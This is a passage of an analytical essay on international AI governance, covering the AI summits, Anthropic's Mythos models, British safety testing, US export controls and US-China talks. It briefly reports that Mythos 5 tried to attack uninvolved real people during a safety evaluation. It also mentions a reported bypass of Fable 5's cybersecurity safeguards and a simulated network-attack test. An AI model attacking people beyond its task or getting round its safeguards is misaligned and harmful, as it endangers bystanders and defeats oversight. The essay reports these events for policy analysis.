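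The article on Macron showed how the mood had changed since Bletchley by contrasting the 2023 warning of "catastrophic" harm with his promise of lighter regulation. Malay Mail (2025) similarly reported that eagerness to rein in AI had "waned" since the first two summits. In *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's* (Shivaram, 2025), radio presenter Leila Fadel told listeners that the summit series was "becoming less and less about safety".

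The change was real, but the Times's contrast between Bletchley and Paris was partly due to its own editing, which had moved "catastrophic" into the headline of Satariano and Specia's article. An earlier version had quoted a passage on inclusive cooperation that would have fit the Paris summit, as would the Bletchley Declaration's opening on present harms. Paris neglected the part on frontier risk, which a reader who remembered only the headline could easily have taken for the whole of Bletchley.

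### Retreat or correction

People who worried most about frontier risk harshly criticized the Paris statement. In reactions collected by Zvi, one critic called it "a betrayal of the previous two summits", and another complained that it had sidelined weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Their specific grievance was that ministers in Seoul had promised to work on shared thresholds in time for Paris, and the statement's priorities did not include that work. Some critics were still glad that the United States and Britain had not signed, including Wildeford, who called the declaration disappointing in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*. Refusing to sign was therefore poor evidence that a government had stopped caring about safety.

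Others thought the change was overdue. R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, described the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as the end of a rapid "course-correction". It argued that the Biden administration had treated AI mainly as a set of dangers to avoid. Macron's case was more about money, and the survey of computing hubs that Satariano and Mozur later used gives it some support. Europe did have an investment problem, though the survey cannot show that regulation caused it.

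Early in his speech, Vance criticised two European laws by name: the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the GDPR, which covers personal data. Both may be expensive to obey, as he said, but neither is about the risks of frontier AI. Their cost is therefore no evidence that governments had worried too much about biological weapons or loss of control.

Vance's argument about competition was better. He said that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents". The French commission had made a similar argument, and some of Bletchley's critics on the left had accused the largest companies of trying to shape the rules. Wildeford replied that big technology companies mostly lobby against regulation. Both can be right, because a large company may oppose a rule and still cope with it more easily than a small one. But the Seoul commitments covered only the most capable models,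 and would hardly have affected the start-ups and graduate students Vance said he was protecting.

On frontier risk, "retreat" is the fairer word, because Macron could have courted investors and still asked ministers for the thresholds they had promised. The charge that the risks were hype also looks weaker now in at least one area, since Anthropic held back Mythos in 2026 over the kind of cybersecurity risk that had worried the Bletchley signatories.

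Other subjects besides frontier risk also lost ground to investment. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, attended the summit as delegates. They wrote in *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* that the summit was supposed to interrupt the boosterism around AI and offer a vision of it in the public interest. They feared that the "false urgency" of an arms race would eclipse that vision, while companies and governments settled the terms in private. Labour leaders in Paris worried that workers displaced by AI would end up in new jobs with less protection.

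The New Delhi summit continued the shift in February 2026. India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, called its own the AI Impact Summit and focused on spreading the technology's benefits. Unsurprisingly, since most governments have much to gain from access to AI, its declaration drew more signatories than the Paris statement. India's reasons for the change predated Vance's speech. At Bletchley, its delegate had wanted a coalition of nations to set AI policy, and in Seoul the AI ethics specialist Rumman Chowdhury complained, in remarks reported by the Taipei Times, that "very, very few people and organizations" built AI and collected the profits. The New Delhi summit, the first in the Global South, gave that complaint more attention than earlier summits had, and moved the series further from AI safety, the subject for which Sunak had founded it.

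## Two articles on the lack of international rules

The four AI summits produced no binding rules. The New York Times tried to explain the lack of rules on 6 December 2023, five weeks after Bletchley, in an article on how nations were losing a race to tackle AI's harms. In April 2026 Satariano and Paul Mozur described what that lack meant in practice when one American company held a model that alarmed central banks around the world. It is still hard to be certain that Satariano wrote the earlier article, because Deccan Herald's reprint, *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms*, has no byline either.

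### Why the Times thought governments were losing

The December 2023 article attributes the lack of international rules to a "fundamental mismatch" in which AI was advancing too quickly and unpredictably for lawmakers to keep up. Governments also knew too little about the technology, moved slowly, and worried that they would lose its benefits if they made too many rules. Companies policed themselves in the meantime, and rivalry between countries hindered a joint response.

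The main evidence on the speed of regulation comes from the European Union. In 2018 its officials gathered 52 academics, computer scientists and lawyers in a Brussels hotel, and the group's 33 recommendations helped start work on the 125-page draft of the EU AI Act. Margrethe Vestager, the bloc's head of digital policy, called the policy "future proof" in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released.

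Speed is only part of the explanation, because European policymakers had also decided in 2020 to regulate the uses of AI and largely leave the underlying models alone. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who advised the European Commission, sent back 20 pages of comments on a draft of the law and told the Times that anything missing from its list of high-risk uses "would not count". National governments agreed to cover general-purpose models shortly before ChatGPT came out. Some people had therefore seen the gap in time, and a law drafted around models might have stayed relevant longer.

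The reporters illustrated the lack of expertise with examples from Washington. "We're not experts," said Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who had hosted a dinner for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 50 lawmakers. Altman met over 100 members of Congress in the first half of 2023. Microsoft and Google had 169 lobbyists between them, many of whom discussed AI legislation with lawmakers or the White House.

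In May 2023 the White House asked the leaders of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to draw up safety rules for their own companies. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, returned Microsoft's suggestions and told the company to add more promises. Two months later the White House announced voluntary commitments that included outside testing, which most of the companies were already doing. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the approach "brilliant".

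The Times also accused companies of playing governments off against one another. Industry groups told Europeans that regulation would leave them behind the United States, while companies told Americans that China might pull ahead. By October 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed strict rules for general-purpose models because they feared hurting their own start-ups. The article doesn't show that lobbying changed their minds, and governments that want a domestic AI industry have their own reasons to oppose such rules. But the warnings gave each government a reason to wait for the others to regulate first.

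The article was too pessimistic about whether the EU could finish its law. Gibson Dunn's *Artificial Intelligence Review and Outlook* (2024), a law firm's survey, dates the political agreement on the EU AI Act to 8 December 2023, two days after the Times published, and lawmakers approved the Act the following year. The article's doubts about what would happen next have proved more accurate. According to Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and the need for growth have since pushed the EU away from safety and towards "competitiveness".

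### The code of conduct promised in Lulea

The best example of failed cooperation in the December 2023 article comes from a two-day meeting in Lulea, Sweden, in May 2023, where Vestager and Raimondo met Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state. When it ended, Vestager promised that a transatlantic code of conduct for AI would appear "within weeks". She asked colleagues in Brussels to spread her social media post about it, and called the pact a "huge step in a race we can't afford to lose". Months later, no code had appeared, and the United States had announced its own guidelines.

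An attendee told the Times that Blinken had criticised Europe for pressing on with rules that could harm American companies. Thierry Breton, a European commissioner, retorted that the United States could not dictate European policy. In the State Department's milder account, Blinken stressed the need for a "unified approach". One unnamed attendee's account is weak evidence for why two governments failed to agree. Still, the disagreement seems to have been real, because JD Vance made much the same complaint publicly in Paris 21 months later, under a different president.

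Officials on both sides replied that they had worked together on the voluntary code that the Group of 7 issued in October 2023. That reply is fair, since Europe and the United States did eventually support a common code, about five months after Lulea and in a larger group. But the code left companies free to police themselves, which was the article's main criticism.

The article ends with Bletchley, mentioning the 12-paragraph declaration and the plan to meet again before concluding, "The talks, in the end, produced a deal to keep talking." This is the paper's own judgement, not one attributed to an official or analyst, and it is harsher than the one Satariano and Specia made in November. The conclusion also leaves out the agreement to test models before release, the part of Bletchley that would matter most when Anthropic announced Mythos.

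### Who could use Mythos

Satariano and Mozur's article, as reprinted in the Miami Herald, describes a scramble for access to the model in the two weeks after that announcement. The governor of the Bank of England warned that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber-risk world open", and the European Central Bank began quietly asking banks about their defences. Most of the governments involved could not examine the model themselves.

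| Who | Position in April 2026 | Grounds or circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| More than 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft | Access | They provide technology used in critical infrastructure and could repair flaws |
| Britain | Access | Its AI Security Institute tested the model and published the results |
| European Commission | No access after at least three meetings | The two sides had not agreed on how to share the model |
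| Germany's cybersecurity agency | No access, but its president met Anthropic staff | The article gives no reason |
| China and Russia | No access | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted AI to defend democracies against autocratic adversaries |

Anthropic told the Times that it was limiting access for safety and security. Governments and companies had sent it a great many requests, and some might not have the expertise to evaluate such a model safely. Anthropic expected other developers to release models with similar abilities within about 18 months, so the restriction gave defenders only a head start.

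The reporters then described, in their own voice, a time of "minimal international cooperation on AI", with no equivalent of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, no shared inspections, and no agreed rules for handling a model like Mythos. This is among the plainest judgements in articles that carry Satariano's name.

None of that shows that Anthropic should have given more people access to Mythos. Every additional user is another opportunity for theft, and the company was already investigating a report that unauthorised users had reached a version of the model. Foreign customers also benefit when Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw in its products. Many experts the article quoted or summarised praised the company's caution. Even the nuclear comparison supports some restriction, since the treaty limits who may have the weapons.

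A treaty adds published criteria and a way to check that countries keep to them. Eduardo Levy Yeyati, a former chief economist at Argentina's central bank, told the reporters that a company could restrict access by criteria that were "opaque and unappealable". His objection holds even if Anthropic chose sensibly. The European Commission was responsible to 27 countries and had no one to appeal to when its talks with the company stalled.

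### Why Britain was the exception

The article reports that Britain had access but does not fully explain why. The most likely reason is that Britain already had a team able to test a dangerous model, and Anthropic knew the team.

Sunak's government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit. Companies were slow to give it the early access they had promised at Bletchley, but it studied more than 30 systems in about two years, in areas including cyberattacks, chemistry and biology.

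In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The change fitted a new political mood, but the institute still described its field as "AI safety and security research". It also worked on cyberattacks and biology, the two subjects that had most worried the Bletchley signatories, so Britain had spent over two years preparing to examine a model like Mythos.

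For the April evaluation, the institute used a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The simulation didn't show that Mythos could break into a defended bank, but it gave other governments a result that didn't come from the company that built the model.

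Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had both Mythos and Fable, a related Anthropic model, before release. Britain's close security ties with the United States probably also helped. Olson's *Anthropic’s Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy* (2026) mentions that Sunak is now an adviser to Anthropic, though that alone does not show that he influenced the decision.

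This history is the best reply to "a deal to keep talking" because it shows what a summit does for a new institution, which someone looking only for binding rules will miss. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had already observed that the search for a single global body was fading and that many people expected overlapping institutions instead. In May and June 2026 the AI Security Institute announced partnerships with Australia's AI safety institute and with Germany, whose cybersecurity agency had been unable to test Mythos. Such contacts can spread knowledge about a model to countries that don't have access to it.

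Testing also has dangers. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that during one of the institute's evaluations in July 2026, Mythos 5, a later version, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. If that could happen to some of the most experienced testers in any government, Anthropic had reason to be wary of less experienced ones.

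### Washington takes control of access

In April Anthropic decided who could use its model, but by mid-June the American government was making that decision. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and reserved Mythos 5 for vetted partners, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this use of export controls unprecedented.

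The government was apparently worried about a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written case, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. According to a University of Surrey summary, the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not separate foreign from American users at short notice. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown that Friday night.

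These events complicate the December 2023 argument about speed. The United States restricted a new model three days after its release, using powers it already had. Governments can act quickly when they act alone, which suggests that rivalry has done more than slow lawmaking to prevent agreement on international rules.

The ban applied to US allies too. Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking for an exemption, and Washington reportedly answered that there was "zero chance", according to TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The EU had secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but lost it within days. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* reported that Macron wanted wider access so that Europeans could protect their energy, water and health networks.

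Macron hosted the G7 leaders at Evian from 15 to 17 June. They assigned finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. According to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, they also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies use advanced American models. Such a scheme could provide the agreed rule on access that Satariano and Mozur had found missing, but only for a small group.

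Founders and chief executives of AI companies took part in that discussion. The G7 Research Group noted that such executives had never before joined G7 leaders at a working session of this kind, and the Policy Center for the New South called the companies "quasi-diplomatic players". In 2023 the Times had described executives teaching lawmakers about AI, and three years later they were discussing with presidents which countries could have it.

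On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026). All of them were American, as Chatham House noted in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The department ended all restrictions on 30 June, a date that Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive* confirms. But in mid-July CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) found that officials were still choosing who could use the newest systems. A White House official denied that the government approved releases.

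The Chatham House commentary argued that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes would weaken the shared evidence that governments need in a crisis. The American case for restricting foreign access to models is stronger for general use than for testing. Officials who want to keep a hacking tool from spreading have reason to limit how many people use it, but a few British evaluators add little to that risk and may find faults that Americans missed.

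Britain's access became less certain when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the AI Security Institute, though comparable American organisations received it. The Financial Times, whose report TNW summarised, said this was the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave no public reason. Meanwhile, the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks.

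Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their next models from the British until American authorities had tested them, according to Politico's sources, cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the aim was to secure American systems first. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had then dropped the request, and The Straits Times carried the account in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

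Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI, said that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and wanted governments to make independent testing compulsory. Britain could require a reluctant company to have a model tested before selling it there, but it could not overrule an American order to keep the model in the United States. The Surrey researchers address this problem better, advising countries that depend on American AI to negotiate guarantees of access with the American government rather than rely on commercial contracts.

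### A dialogue with China

In May 2026, during Trump's visit to China, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended modest aims. The two sides would exchange technical practices on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, but would not discuss export controls or access to American models. The paper also urged both countries to send technical experts along with senior officials, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva had stalled.

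The September agreement was similarly modest. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a communication channel for serious incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

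The White House said that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. China's State Council published almost the same text but called the technology AI throughout. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages. The difference is trivial in itself, but a little discouraging in an agreement meant to prevent misunderstandings.

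This, too, was a deal to keep talking. One advantage over Bletchley's is that it would give the countries that build most of the leading systems a direct line to each other in an emergency. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argued that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Officials who have already met are more likely to believe each other's warnings, which is useful even without a treaty.

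However, the announced terms include no inspections and no limits on any model, so the gap that Satariano and Mozur described in April remains. They reported that many Chinese banks and energy companies run software in which Mythos found flaws. The terms do not settle whether Washington would have to warn Beijing if thieves stole a model like Mythos from an American company.
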